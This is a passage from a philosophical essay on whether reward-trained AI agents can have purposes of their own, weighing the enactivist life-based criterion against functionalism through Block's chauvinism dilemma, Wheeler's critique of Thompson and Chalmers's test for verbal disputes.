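Fermín Fulda thinks philosophers misdescribe bacteria because they assume that an agent must be able to think. In *Natural Agency* (2017), he argues that this assumption leaves them to choose between calling *E. coli* a mere automaton and giving it some sort of mind. He finds neither believable, since a bacterium adapts to its circumstances too well to be a mere machine but lacks the open-ended flexibility of a thinker. He proposes an ecological account instead, which he shares with Denis Walsh. Walsh's *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015) applies it to organisms in general. On this account, an agent is anything that can pursue a goal by responding to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that its surroundings present.

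Agency of this kind is a capacity of the whole organism in its setting, and it comes in degrees. Attributing it to a cell doesn't require finding a representation of sugar inside the cell or an intention to reach it. On this account, receptors and motors can fully explain how each tumble happens, while the goal and the affordance explain why tumbling less often was the appropriate response.

The policy responds to the same gradient in the same way, so its behaviour gives it some claim to be a modest kind of agent. Fulda could reply that a real cell can do much more than a policy that only climbs gradients, since *E. coli* also seeks suitable temperatures and avoids poisons. But that reply wouldn't exclude a language-model agent, which can do a great many things.

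A better reply is that sugar is an opportunity only for something that can use it. The bacterium can eat the sugar, but the policy got something from it only during training, when sugar brought reward. Walsh takes roughly this line in a 2024 paper with Johannes Jaeger and others, arguing that algorithms can't recognise what is relevant to them because they lack the self-producing organisation of living things. But the ecological account then relies on the life-based criterion, rather than on behaviour, to determine what counts as an opportunity, so it offers no independent support for that criterion.

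A similar problem came up when Samir Okasha compared four concepts of agency that biologists use, work that the philosopher of biology Moss discusses in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024). Okasha found that the most suitable concept, which requires flexible, goal-directed responses to changing conditions, also fits some artificial systems. He concluded that none of the four captures autonomy, which he thought is intuitively what sets organisms apart. Moss suspects that this reasoning is circular, because anyone who starts by treating agency as whatever is special to organisms will find that only organisms have it.

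### Verdicts on the two climbers

The accounts disagree partly because their proponents want different things from the concept of a goal. Control theorists want to predict where a system will end up, and selected-effects theorists want to say when it has gone wrong. Neither needs the outcome to be good for the system, whereas defenders of the life-based criterion most want to explain how it can be. The policy's claim to a goal of its own is strongest on accounts that require only behaviour or training history, and the bacterium's is strongest on those that consider what the sugar is for.

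| Account | What makes the goal the system's own | *E. coli* | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-based criterion | The system produces itself and would run down otherwise | Yes | No |
| Control (Rosenblueth and colleagues, Ashby, McShea) | It corrects its course towards an outcome, though the account can't tell its own goals from ones that others set | Yes | Yes |
| Selected effects (Millikan) | Past effects explain why the disposition exists | Yes | Yes, if training counts as selection |
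| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | It learned to act for the sake of later success | Apparently not | Yes |
| Organisational (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno) | Its parts maintain the whole that maintains them | Yes | No |
| Ecological (Fulda, Walsh) | It responds to what its surroundings offer it | Yes | Yes by behaviour, no if sugar has to be of use to it |

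## Whether the criterion is biological chauvinism

Functionalists think that denying a trained agent purposes of its own because it doesn't make its own chips is like denying that a machine has memory because it has no blood. Defenders of the life-based criterion reply that functionalists would attribute purposes to almost everything. Ned Block argued in the 1970s that both complaints tend to be justified, because a theory of mind that isn't too narrow is usually too broad, and vice versa.

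### The Coke machine and the men in the head

*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block 1978) begins with two older theories. Physicalism, as Block uses the word, identifies pain with a particular physical state, such as a state of the brain. He calls it chauvinist because it implies that a creature without a brain could never be in pain, however much it behaved as if it were. Behaviourism identifies wanting something with being disposed to behave in certain ways. He calls it liberal because a thing might behave in those ways without wanting anything.

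Functionalism tries to do better by including the states inside a system, though only for what they do. Block illustrated it with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its resting state, the machine gives a Coke for ten cents. If it gets five cents, it gives nothing but moves into another state, in which five cents gets a Coke and ten cents gets a Coke and five cents change. The machine could be made of cogs or circuits, because each state is defined only by its connections with the coins, the Cokes and the other state. Functionalists think that a person's wants are states of this general sort in a vastly more complicated system, though none of them thinks that the machine wants another five cents.

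Block then imagined a body that looks human but has a crowd of little men inside its head. Lights show them which signals are arriving from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. Each man has one trivial job, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Together they carry out every step in a table that describes a real person. Functionalism seems to imply that the body has that person's mental states, and Block thought this counted against the theory.

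Functionalists can try to avoid the problem by taking their description of the mind from scientific psychology, which is much more detailed than common sense. But that description may fit only human beings. If Martians arrived whose minds worked on different principles, the theory would imply that they had no minds, even if people could trade and make friends with them. Describing the system's inputs and outputs raises the same difficulty. If the inputs must be nerve signals, then creatures without nerves have no minds, but if they can be almost anything, the economy of a small country might have one. Block concluded that every version of functionalism either denies minds to some things that have them or grants minds to some things that don't.

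The life-based criterion developed under similar pressure. Its defenders added precariousness to exclude a settled grid of squares, and closure of constraints to exclude the UK's electricity grid. A theorist who continues this way may end up with a definition that fits only organisms, without knowing whether that is because only organisms have purposes or because she kept adding conditions until nothing else qualified.

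### When is a reason for exclusion a prejudice?

Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies a mental property to systems that in fact have it. To show that the life-based criterion is chauvinist in this sense, a critic would first have to show that some system it excludes has purposes of its own, which is what the two sides disagree about. It is easier to examine the reason for the exclusion. For example, lacking blood is a bad reason to deny that machines can remember faces, even if they can't.

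Two checks help show whether a feature is relevant to a property. The first is to take a case where everyone agrees the property is present, change only that feature, and see whether the property disappears. If doctors replaced a woman's blood with a synthetic fluid that carried oxygen equally well, for example, she would still recognise her sister. The second is to ask why the feature matters and check that the answer doesn't assume the conclusion.

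*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) shows why the second check is needed. It concludes that rich senses, varied behaviour and an ability to adapt don't give a robot an interest in its own continued existence, a "metabolic stake" in what happens to it, or genuine norms. It also discusses Nasuto and Bishop's thought experiment about a zombie mouse, which looks for food and avoids predators just as a real mouse does but has no genuine agency. If the zombie also matches a real mouse in its internal organisation, the thought experiment assumes what a functionalist denies, because on her view the zombie would then have a mouse's aims.

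The idea of a metabolic stake offers more of a reason, but it could refer to the chemicals in a living thing, its descent from other living things, or the way it keeps rebuilding itself. A charge of chauvinism could be fair against one of these reasons but not the others.

### What living things consist of

Enactivists can easily answer the accusation that they favour carbon. Maturana and Varela didn't specify what an autopoietic system's components had to be, and Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure mentions no particular molecule. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts strong enactivism, which ties autonomy to metabolic self-production, with softer organisational accounts on which synthetic systems can maintain themselves without copying biological metabolism. Even the strong version allows a metabolism with different chemistry.

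The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a similar answer in the debate about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that only living systems are likely to be conscious, but he rejects "carbon chauvinism" and allows that some living systems might not be carbon-based.

Soto and Sonnenschein can't give this answer, because they hold that the functions of organisms are inseparable from their particular molecules. Their view fails the first check. Proteins come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and cells build theirs almost entirely in one form. A mirror-image *E. coli* would contain none of the ordinary bacterium's proteins, but it would swim towards mirror-image sugar, rebuild its mirror-image enzymes and die without food. Anyone who thinks the ordinary bacterium has purposes seems to have no reason to deny them to its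 mirror image.

Rosa Cao, whose work Seth cites, makes a more careful argument that materials matter, which is that evolution has made the brain's functions depend closely on its chemistry. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by drifting through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would need to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling depends on their own upkeep.

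This gives a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a brain in silicon. It has much less bearing on purpose, because a trained agent isn't a copy of a brain, and a system might have aims without having human aims. A system also doesn't gain purposes just because its activity is inseparable from its material. Seth describes work by the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution to configure chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were in relation to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. These circuits were tied to their hardware in a way that ordinary software isn't, but nobody supposes that this gave them purposes of their own.

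Block also argued that finding two things to be made of different materials doesn't show that they differ in the physical property that matters. Wood, metal and glass have different microscopic structures, yet they can all be at the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average energy. Anyone who thinks materials matter therefore has to name the relevant property. The best candidate is probably the instability that Nave stresses. But instability matters to the life-based criterion only because it forces a system to renew its parts, and many materials besides proteins are unstable.

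In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (June 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related argument about consciousness, separating two views that often go together. The first is that computers lack some biological feature they would need to do everything a conscious animal does. The second is that a computer might match a frog in its behaviour and in the general workings of its mind, but still not be conscious because of what it is made of or how its fine details work.

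The first view has little bearing on purpose. Defenders of the life-based criterion usually say that an agent's capabilities are irrelevant, so their position resembles the second view. Schwitzgebel argues against the second view that intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many kinds of material across the observable universe, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only life on Earth, and perhaps a few other lucky cases, were made of a material that supports consciousness. Anyone who accepts that some alien materials support consciousness but denies that computer chips can has to say which differences between them matter.

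The argument works against Soto and Sonnenschein's claim about molecules, but it doesn't undermine a criterion based on self-production. Aliens that evolved by natural selection must have descended from things that reproduced, and those things would have had to build and repair themselves in some chemistry. The criterion would admit them without favouring Earth. But it might exclude distant descendants that had replaced their bodies with durable, factory-made ones, so it still needs a defence against people who think such creatures would have kept their purposes.

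### Where living things come from

The exclusion might instead rest on ancestry, since Soto and Sonnenschein also require a living ancestor and no machine has one.

Some of a thing's properties do depend on its history. Block asks his reader to imagine a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of himself. The reader may remember his bar mitzvah, but the duplicate only seems to remember one, because it never had one. Saying so involves no prejudice, since remembering an event requires having been there. Block accepts that functionalism can't define such states by their present role, and he limits the theory to what he calls "narrow" mental states, which depend only on what is going on within the person.

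Having a purpose seems closer to being thirsty than to remembering. The duplicate would get thirsty and look for water. If the original was halfway through writing a novel, the duplicate couldn't, strictly speaking, resume it, having never started it. But it could want to finish the book and work on the next chapter, and it would be strange to say that this aim wasn't its own.

Proponents of the selected-effects account would object that the duplicate's organs, like Swampman's, have no functions yet. But their account supports requiring past selection, not descent from living things. If training counts as selection, a trained agent might meet their requirement without such descent. Anyone who insists on descent from living things has to explain what it contributes that selection doesn't.

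The ancestry rule is hard to apply to living cells in new arrangements. Seth describes how Michael Levin's group makes xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and behave in ways one wouldn't expect from the cells' evolutionary history. The group has also made moving clusters from human windpipe cells, which normally stay where they are. Although each cell has a long line of ancestors, the cluster doesn't descend from another cluster. If a xenobot has purposes as a whole, the evidence for them has to come from how it works now.

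*Diverse Intelligence*, a reply to Seth, concludes from cases like these that nobody is likely to set convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and surprising abilities in very simple systems. The hybrids also matter for purpose, because they make it arbitrary to draw a line by either material or origin. The surprising abilities are less relevant, since defenders of the life-based criterion don't deny that non-living things can have such abilities. Neither consideration shows that a system with purposes could be organised in any way at all.

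### Wheeler's argument about organisation

Most defenders of the criterion give the organisational reason. They hold that a trained agent lacks purposes of its own because of how it works, and that anything that worked in the right way would have them. *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (Wheeler 2011) gives reasons to think that one part of this requirement is unnecessary. It criticises Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), which sets out the enactivist view at length.

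Thompson uses Varela's 1979 definition of autonomy. Under it, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to be generated and to exist as a network, make the system a unit in whatever domain they occupy, and determine how it can interact with its surroundings. This is looser than the definition Thompson later wrote with Di Paolo, because it doesn't mention precariousness. An autopoietic system is an autonomous system whose boundary and domain are both material. A cell qualifies because it makes a physical membrane and exists among chemicals.

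Thompson thinks that some autonomous systems aren't autopoietic. The nervous system is a unit because of how it links sensing with movement, and an insect colony is a unit because of its social life and territory. Neither makes a membrane around itself. Thompson also defines cognition, in its simplest form, as what an autonomous system does when it is adaptive, so cognition doesn't require a self-made material boundary. But when he discusses purpose, he endorses Di Paolo's claim that adaptivity must rest on autopoiesis, because otherwise an observer is only reading purposes into the system. Wheeler asks what the material boundary contributes. His argument runs as follows:

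1. According to Thompson, a purpose is "immanent", or roughly what this debate calls intrinsic, if the system has it because of how the whole is organised. The model is Kant's organism, in which each part both produces the other parts and is produced by them.
2. The processes of any autonomous system already depend on one another for their generation.
3. The parts of a system needn't be lumps of matter. In a society of animals, one part might be a position in the dominance hierarchy, which exists only in relation to the other positions.
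4. An autonomous system therefore already has parts that produce one another, so it already has immanent purposes.
5. Autopoiesis adds only that the boundary and the domain are material, and this addition isn't needed for purpose.

If Wheeler is right, a self-made membrane has no bearing on whether a system has purposes, so denying a system purposes because it lacks one is clearly chauvinism.

Wheeler considers the reply, suggested by a remark of Di Paolo's, that perhaps the whole system needn't be autopoietic so long as something at its centre is. An animal would qualify because its brain and body consist of self-producing cells. He responds by imagining that the building blocks of organisms had been autonomous but not autopoietic. They would still have formed self-producing units, and organisms could still have regulated themselves. Everything Thompson uses to explain cognition would still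 be present, so cells seem to have membranes only because of how life happened to turn out.

Wheeler thinks that systems with both living and technological parts create a further problem. Imagine first a robot that is autonomous and adaptive but has no living parts. By Thompson's definitions it is a cognitive system, but if purposes require autopoiesis, all its purposes come from outside. Now imagine a person and some device who together form one autonomous, adaptive system. Thompson has two ways of describing its purposes, and both are costly:

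- If purposes require autopoiesis, the person contributes intrinsic purposes and the device contributes derived ones. But enactivists hold that a system's purposes arise from the behaviour of the whole, so it makes little sense to share them out among the parts.
- If autonomy is enough, the whole pair has intrinsic purposes and the difficulty goes away. But then the robot has them as well, and autopoiesis has lost its special role.

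Thompson could avoid the choice by making autopoiesis a condition of autonomy itself, as he seems to do in some passages of his book. Non-living cognitive systems and hybrids would then be impossible. But the nervous system would also not be autonomous, and an enactivist can hardly say that the nervous system has no part in cognition.

The enactivist idea that a habit such as violin practice has its own norms strengthens Wheeler's case. A habit makes no membrane, so anyone who accepts it as a source of norms already accepts that norms can arise from self-maintenance outside chemistry, although the habit still belongs to a living person.

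Wheeler suspects that Thompson's approach implies that every living thing has something like a mind. He prefers to explain both life and mind in terms of coded information, without suggesting that genes have minds, and he doesn't conclude that robots have purposes. A reader who thinks it absurd to say that a dominance hierarchy has purposes could therefore take his argument as a reason to reject the enactivist account of purpose rather than extend it.

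### The best reply for Thompson

I think Thompson's best reply is to question the second step, because "depend on one another for their generation" can mean two things. Positions in a dominance hierarchy exist because of contests between animals, and the contests happen partly because of the positions, but the contests don't make the animals. If a troop of baboons stopped competing, the hierarchy would vanish but the baboons would still be there, able to form a new one. If a cell's processes stopped, its enzymes and membrane would soon be gone too, which is how Nave distinguished a cell from the electricity control centre.

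Thompson could then say that intrinsic purposes require the stronger kind of generation, in which a system produces the lasting structures that carry out its activity. This is close to closure of constraints. It also resolves the hybrid case. A person makes her own cells, but neither she nor the device makes the device, so the two don't form one closed system whose purposes would have to be divided. The person has purposes of her own, and the device serves them.

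The reply would require Thompson to make two concessions. On the stronger reading, the nervous system isn't autonomous by itself, because the rest of the body feeds it and helps to build it, so he would have to treat it as an organ of an autonomous animal. That seems acceptable, since it is more natural to say that the dog wants water than that the dog's nervous system does. He would also have to give up the idea that the boundary has any special importance. A membrane is just one of the structures that a cell makes and relies on, and an organism that held itself together in some other way would meet the criterion equally well.

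Wheeler's argument defeats the demand for a boundary but not the demand for self-production. It also does less for today's AI agents than it might seem to. A language-model agent isn't autonomous even in Varela's loose sense, since its parameters don't depend on its activity. The agent that named itself sami came a little closer, because each session shaped the notes it left for its next awakening, and those notes shaped the next session. But the notes would have stayed on the disk even if the sessions had stopped. Wheeler's argument would matter more for an agent that earned the money for its own servers, because only the demand for self-made hardware would exclude it.

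Seth discusses the same boundary in relation to agency as well as consciousness. He says that the goals of living things typically come from within, whereas AI agents and robots may have only a weak kind of agency that depends on an observer. But he also allows that a physical robot could have real needs for energy and for keeping its structure intact, and so could genuinely regulate itself without producing itself. A robot that slows down before its motors overheat is staying within a physical limit that exists whether or not anyone observes it. Its designers built in the response, just as evolution built in the bacterium's. If goals can come from within without self-production, defenders of the criterion need another reason to require it.

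### A functional description of self-maintenance

A functionalist could adopt closure of constraints, even though functionalism and the life-based criterion look like opposites, because closure is a claim about what the parts of a system do for one another. Block's way of defining pain shows how. Suppose common sense held only that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. A functionalist could then define pain without using the word. To be in pain is to be in some state that results from skin damage and causes both the cry and a second state, which wrinkles the brow.

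Similarly, one could say that a system has a purpose of its own if some of its structures decay unless they are replaced, and if each of these structures steers a process needed to replace another. This is cruder than Montévil and Mossio's definition, but it has the same form. It doesn't require cells or carbon, so any system with such structures would qualify. Seth accepts something similar about consciousness. He says that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter may turn out to be a pattern of functional organisation at a finer level, and that in that case "life would still matter".

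The roles do differ from those in the Coke machine, because they involve actually making things and wearing out, and no calculation does either. Seth gives digestion as an example of a function that needs real material, since a computer that simulates a stomach doesn't break down any food. Functionalists who think mental states are computations will therefore reject the definition, but those who think only that mental states are whatever plays a certain causal role have no objection in principle, because breaking down food is a causal role too.

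Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, holds a view of this broader kind. She doesn't assume that every mental state is a computation, and she sets out to say in functional terms what an agent is, whatever its material. She lists five features:

- It tracks and protects its own continued operation, which she calls self-preservation.
- It can start actions by itself.
- Its beliefs, intentions and dispositions carry over from one time to another.
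- It can recognise reasons and adjust what it does accordingly.
- Its underlying character stays stable.

Self-preservation comes first on the list, but the functionalist and the defender of the life-based criterion relate it to goals in opposite ways. On the life-based account, an organism has goals because its existence depends on what it does. Sekatskaya, the functionalist, starts with a system that already has long-term goals and treats self-preservation as a means to them, since the system must keep track of its own operation to achieve them. Her version doesn't require the system to make any of its parts.

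Sekatskaya's version therefore doesn't explain how the system's first goals come to be its own. A laptop that dims its screen when the battery is low protects its continued operation, but it does so for the sake of its owner's work. She can exclude the laptop because it lacks most of the other features, but a defender of the criterion can still ask whose goals an agent with all five features is pursuing. To answer this, she needs something like Butlin's account of learning.

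Sekatskaya does offer a useful argument against treating the biological pattern as necessary. Any animal that can plan can also start an action by itself, but a language model can reason at length in text while doing nothing until someone sends a message. She concludes that the two abilities occur together in animals by an accident of evolution, because animals had to find food and escape predators long before they evolved complex thought. The same could be true of goals and self-production. Evolution could only work on things that rebuilt and copied themselves, so every goal-seeker it produced would be a self-producer, whether or not having goals required it.

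This possibility undermines any argument that relies only on the known cases. It doesn't show that goals actually exist without self-production, and a defender will say that a language model doesn't show this either, because the purposes behind its reasoning belong to somebody else. But it does show that both sides can describe purpose functionally and still disagree about which roles matter. A criterion described in functional terms can also be chauvinist, since the theory that excluded Block's Martians was a functional one.

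### Is functionalism too liberal about purpose?

Defenders of the criterion can in turn accuse their critics of being too permissive. If playing the right role is enough for having purposes, they say, then absurd things will have them. Most of the best-known examples concern consciousness, and they are somewhat less persuasive when applied to purpose.

Block imagines a body controlled by little men in its head. Many people feel sure that if someone stepped on its foot, nobody would be in pain, except perhaps the men. They may be less sure that the body has no aims. It would keep appointments, look for a tap after a long walk and take another road if the usual one were closed, and none of the men would know about the appointments. A company can aim to enter a new market without anyone supposing that it feels anything. Some people will still say that the body's aims are only apparent, but it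 isn't obvious that the body has none, whereas a river obviously has no wish to reach the sea.

Derek Shiller raises a stranger possibility, which Seth reports. If we can divide a thing into parts however we like, the water in a bucket may briefly have the same organisation as a brain. Shiller therefore restricts what counts as a part, requiring for instance that it play its role through causal powers of its own, and he argues that current neural network models don't meet such requirements. The bucket is simpler to rule out as a case of purpose. A system pursues a goal only if it would adjust when things went differently, and a chance arrangement of water molecules wouldn't. An agent that tries another repair after a failed test does adjust, whether or not its artificial neurons are genuine parts.

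Thermostats are a more serious problem, because they do adjust. A functionalist who doesn't want to credit them with purposes of their own has to require more, such as learning from consequences or having beliefs and desires. But *E. coli* has no beliefs, and a single cell doesn't learn its response to sugar in the way that Butlin requires. If a bacterium has purposes, then a functionalist who demands beliefs is guilty of chauvinism in favour of intelligent things. Block's dilemma therefore affects both sides, and neither can settle the matter by accusing the other of chauvinism.

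Schwitzgebel also objects to theories that allow two systems to match in everything but consciousness. He expects consciousness to make a difference to a creature's mental life. If two creatures learn, talk, cooperate and plan for the distant future equally well, he finds it odd to say that only one is conscious, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it. The life-based criterion invites a similar objection, since Barandiaran and Egbert accept that the norms it identifies don't cause anything.

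For a bacterium, enactivists can repeat that the norm only determines which swims count as successes. The complaint carries more weight for people. When a student goes to the library because she wants to finish her thesis, her purpose is part of what causes her to go. An account that explains only the standard for success leaves out this causal role, which is part of what we ordinarily mean by her purpose. Something in a trained agent might play the same role even though the agent has no life to maintain.

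### Does self-production bear on having a purpose?

The requirement for particular molecules failed the first check, and the requirement for living ancestors could be justified only by appealing to selection or present organisation. Self-production does much better on the second check because it gives a reason to count the swim towards galactose as a success and the swim towards fucose as a mistake. A critic can doubt that this amounts to a purpose, but can't call it irrelevant in the way that blood is irrelevant to remembering a face.

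The first check is harder for the criterion. The invulnerable composer suddenly stopped maintaining herself, yet she seemed to keep her aims. The debate about consciousness has a slower version of her story, in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon devices that respond to signals just as the cells did. Seth gives two objections to this version. The first, from Block, is that it begs the question, because anyone who thinks consciousness depends on living cells will expect consciousness to fade as the cells are replaced. The second, developed by Godfrey-Smith, is that silicon parts would work differently inside, so the person's behaviour would change.

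The second objection has little force against a story about purpose. Suppose the replacements extend to the rest of the composer's body, and by the end she is slower, more irritable and no longer cares for Wagner. People change in such ways after an illness without losing their purposes. The story requires only that she still has some aims, such as finishing the opera.

Block's objection does carry over. A committed defender of the criterion will say that the composer's purposes faded as her self-production did. But they can't have turned into derived purposes, because no designer, user or observer gave her the opera as a task, and the surgeons only wanted their devices to pass on signals. The defender must then conclude that a person still rewriting her third act has no purpose in doing so, and the only ground for that conclusion is the criterion itself.

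Self-production can therefore be a principled ground for having purposes without being the only one. Many countries grant citizenship to people born on their territory, but if the law also lets people naturalise, an official would be wrong to turn away everyone born abroad. Similarly, a defender of the life-based criterion is right that a trained agent doesn't make its own chips, but she still has to show that self-production is the only ground for having purposes.

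## Whether the criterion is a definition or a discovery

The claim that self-production is the only ground for having purposes of one's own might be just a definition. Geologists, for example, call a grain "sand" by convention if it measures between 0.0625 and 2 millimetres across. Defenders of the life-based criterion usually write as if they had discovered a fact about bacteria. Whether they have depends on which of at least four things they mean by "only living things have intrinsic purposes".

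### Four ways to mean the sentence

A theorist could stipulate the criterion by reserving "intrinsic purpose" for goals grounded in self-production. No observation of agents could then count for or against it, and a critic could object only that her usage is confusing or useless. The stipulation would also not put her in disagreement with Butlin, who uses "goal" for something else.

She could instead mean that this is what people already have in mind when they speak of a purpose of one's own. The evidence would then be how competent speakers judge cases, including imaginary ones. The case of the dandelion supports her, but the invulnerable composer and religious belief do not. Billions of people believe in a god who has purposes but neither eats nor decays. They may be wrong, but they aren't contradicting themselves, as they would be if they believed in a married bachelor.

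Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, accepts the enactivist account of life but distrusts ordinary usage. He points out that some people count only humans as agents, while others include bacteria and perhaps certain robots but exclude plants. He prefers operational definitions, which tell researchers what to look for.

A definition of that kind can be a proposed improvement on the ordinary concept. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *Moby-Dick* where Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael needn't disagree with Linnaeus about anatomy. Biologists stopped calling whales fish because their way of grouping animals explains more.

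Whether a new concept is an improvement depends on what it helps explain and what it leaves out. The life-based concept led Barandiaran and Egbert to a model in which a cell's norms follow from its chemistry. But it leaves out the spider's search for a mate and the composer's third act, which are among the clearest cases of purpose. The word "purpose" also keeps its old associations when it is redefined. Someone who hears that an AI agent has no purposes may well conclude that it won't keep trying when something gets in its way, which doesn't follow from the life-based definition.

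The most ambitious reading of the sentence treats it as a discovery, like the one chemists made about water. People could recognise water long before chemistry, as the clear liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst. Chemists later found that it consists of H₂O, which explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. This was a discovery, even though a liquid that merely looks like water no longer counts as water. A defender of the criterion could likewise say that we recognise purposes in a thirsty dog or a hurrying commuter, and that investigation shows these purposes depend on self-production.

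For this to work, she needs a way to recognise purposes without mentioning life, and she probably has one. The dog persists, adjusts to circumstances and can fail, and nobody else gave it the goal. She also needs self-production to explain those features, just as being H₂O explains why water boils. This is much harder to show, because the simulated cells that swam towards food would have done much the same without producing themselves.

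Anyone who treats the criterion as a discovery should worry that "purpose" may cover more than one thing, as "jade" does. People thought jade was a single stone until nineteenth-century chemists found that the name covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a bacterium's swimming and a composer's revisions rest on different things, "purpose" is more like "jade" than like "water", which names one substance. A trained agent could then have the composer's sort of purpose without the bacterium's.

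Defenders of the criterion have tightened it to exclude the electricity control centre and loosened it to include dormant spores, which suggests that they aren't stipulating a definition. A stipulation can't get a case wrong, so they must have been checking the criterion against cases they had already judged in some other way. They therefore can't dismiss the composer by saying she falls outside the definition.

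### Which things, and because of what

A related debate concerns "life-mind continuity", the thesis that life and mind are connected at a deep level. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, argues that philosophers have confused several claims under this name. One is about which things are alive and which have minds, and another is about whether the properties that make something alive are part of what makes something a mind. Conditions that happen to hold on Earth could explain why everything with a mind is alive, even if life and mind share no important property.

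Oest finds a slip of this kind in an early paper by Godfrey-Smith, who reasoned that if the pattern characteristic of mind includes the pattern characteristic of life, a thinking thing must have a lot of what it takes to be alive, which is not the same as being alive. Oest combines the ways the two groups of things could overlap with the ways their properties could be related, and gets thirteen consistent positions, where philosophers had usually distinguished two or three. He grants that even this scheme leaves out a good deal, including what "continuity" means.

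The distinction applies directly to purpose. To deny purposes to a machine built tomorrow, a defender needs the claim about properties.

Oest suggests that such claims might differ in what they predict. If the turnover of materials in metabolism is part of what a mind is, interfering with it should affect thinking differently than if the turnover merely accompanies thinking. To test purpose in the same way, researchers could slow a cell's self-production while leaving its receptors and motors working, and check whether its purposes weakened. But nobody knows how to measure a cell's purposes except by watching its behavior, which its receptors and motors largely determine.

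Oest also contrasts Thompson's method with that of Fred Keijzer, a philosopher who works on simple forms of cognition. Thompson analyses concepts, and argues that the concepts we need to understand human experience also apply to life. Keijzer offers a concept of cognition for scientists to revise as they learn more, and ties it to how living things use structures and events around them to keep their metabolism going. Biological findings might therefore show that Keijzer is wrong, while a critic of Thompson would need another philosophical argument.

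### Doing without the word "purpose"

Chalmers has a test for whether people disagree about anything besides words. He starts from William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people have separated these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

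Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute is to forbid the disputed word and its synonyms, then ask the parties to state a part of the original dispute on which they still disagree. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers thinks questions of the form "What is X?" are especially prone to verbal disputes, and he gives "What is life?" as an example.

Suppose, then, that a defender of the criterion and a functionalist may no longer say "purpose", "goal" or "aim". They can use three other words instead. A system is *self-maintaining* if it makes the structures that keep it going, which would otherwise decay. It *steers* if it corrects its course towards some outcome. Its behaviour is *selected* if the behaviour exists because of its past effects, through evolution or training. Both parties can accept every entry in this table:

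| System | Self-maintaining? | Steers? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes, towards sugar | Yes, by evolution |
| A chemist's atom-for-atom copy of *E. coli* | Yes | Yes, towards sugar | No |
| *E. coli* with its response reversed by a mutation | Yes, until it starves | Yes, away from sugar | No, though its receptors and motors were |
| Reward-trained policy | No | Yes, towards sugar | Yes, by training |
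| The composer, once invulnerable | No | Yes, towards a finished opera | Yes, by evolution and learning |

If having a purpose of its own just means being self-maintaining, much of the dispute disappears. "The bacterium has a purpose of its own and the policy doesn't" becomes "the bacterium is self-maintaining and the policy isn't", which no functionalist denies. The disagreement between Maturana and the later enactivists also narrows because, as Huffermann explains, both think that a cell maintains its own organisation and differ over whether this is the cell's goal.

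Some disagreements remain, though, and the parties can state them in the new vocabulary:

- Can a self-maintaining thing that feels nothing be better or worse off, even if nobody cares about it?
- Does a cell in any sense judge its own condition, or does it only react?
- Does steering in people and animals depend on their being self-maintaining?
- Can a system that isn't self-maintaining tell what matters in a situation it has never met?

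Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, question the enactivist claim that an organism evaluates its own state. The organism would presumably do so through some change in its structure. If that change has to be evaluated in turn, there is an infinite regress. If it doesn't, a blind mechanism is enough, and it is unclear what the word "evaluate" adds. An enactivist can stop the regress by saying that the organism's reaction simply is the evaluation, as when a starving cell's ribosomes stall and it starts to make more amino acids. But the policy also reacts to a falling sugar level, so she can't then deny that it evaluates unless she appeals to self-maintenance again.

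Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues also describe three enactivist views. Those closest to Thompson think living things find meaning in their surroundings. Radical enactivists think simple organisms are directed at things without finding any meaning in them. Followers of Maturana think even the directedness is the observer's illusion. All three camps could agree on every chemical reaction in the cell, so at least some of their disagreement is probably verbal.

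Chalmers allows an exception to his test, since some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements would still be real. Defenders who follow Jonas might say the same about "purpose", since they think we know what purpose is from being alive ourselves. They would then have to give up the claim to be analysing the ordinary concept in terms of self-production, because a concept that can't be put into other words has no such analysis. They would still have to show that this basic property is found in self-producing things and nothing else.

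### Interests without feelings

Enactivists most need to answer whether a thing can be better or worse off without feeling anything. Basl and Sandler argue in *The good of non-sentient entities* that it can. They distinguish taking an interest in something, which requires a mind, from having something in one's interest, which they think doesn't. A sugar maple takes no interest in sunlight or acid rain, yet sunlight is in its interest and acid rain isn't, even if no person or animal gains anything from the tree.

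Basl and Sandler base their view of what is good for an organism on the selected-effects account instead of self-maintenance. If a flower's nectar is there to attract pollinators, then whatever helps the plant attract them is good for it. Basl and Sandler conclude that the same holds for synthetic organisms, which biologists design and build, because someone selected the parts of such an organism for what they do.

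The trouble is that someone also selected the handles of a wheelbarrow for what they do. By the same reasoning, a wheelbarrow has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler look for a way to avoid this and reject each one they consider:

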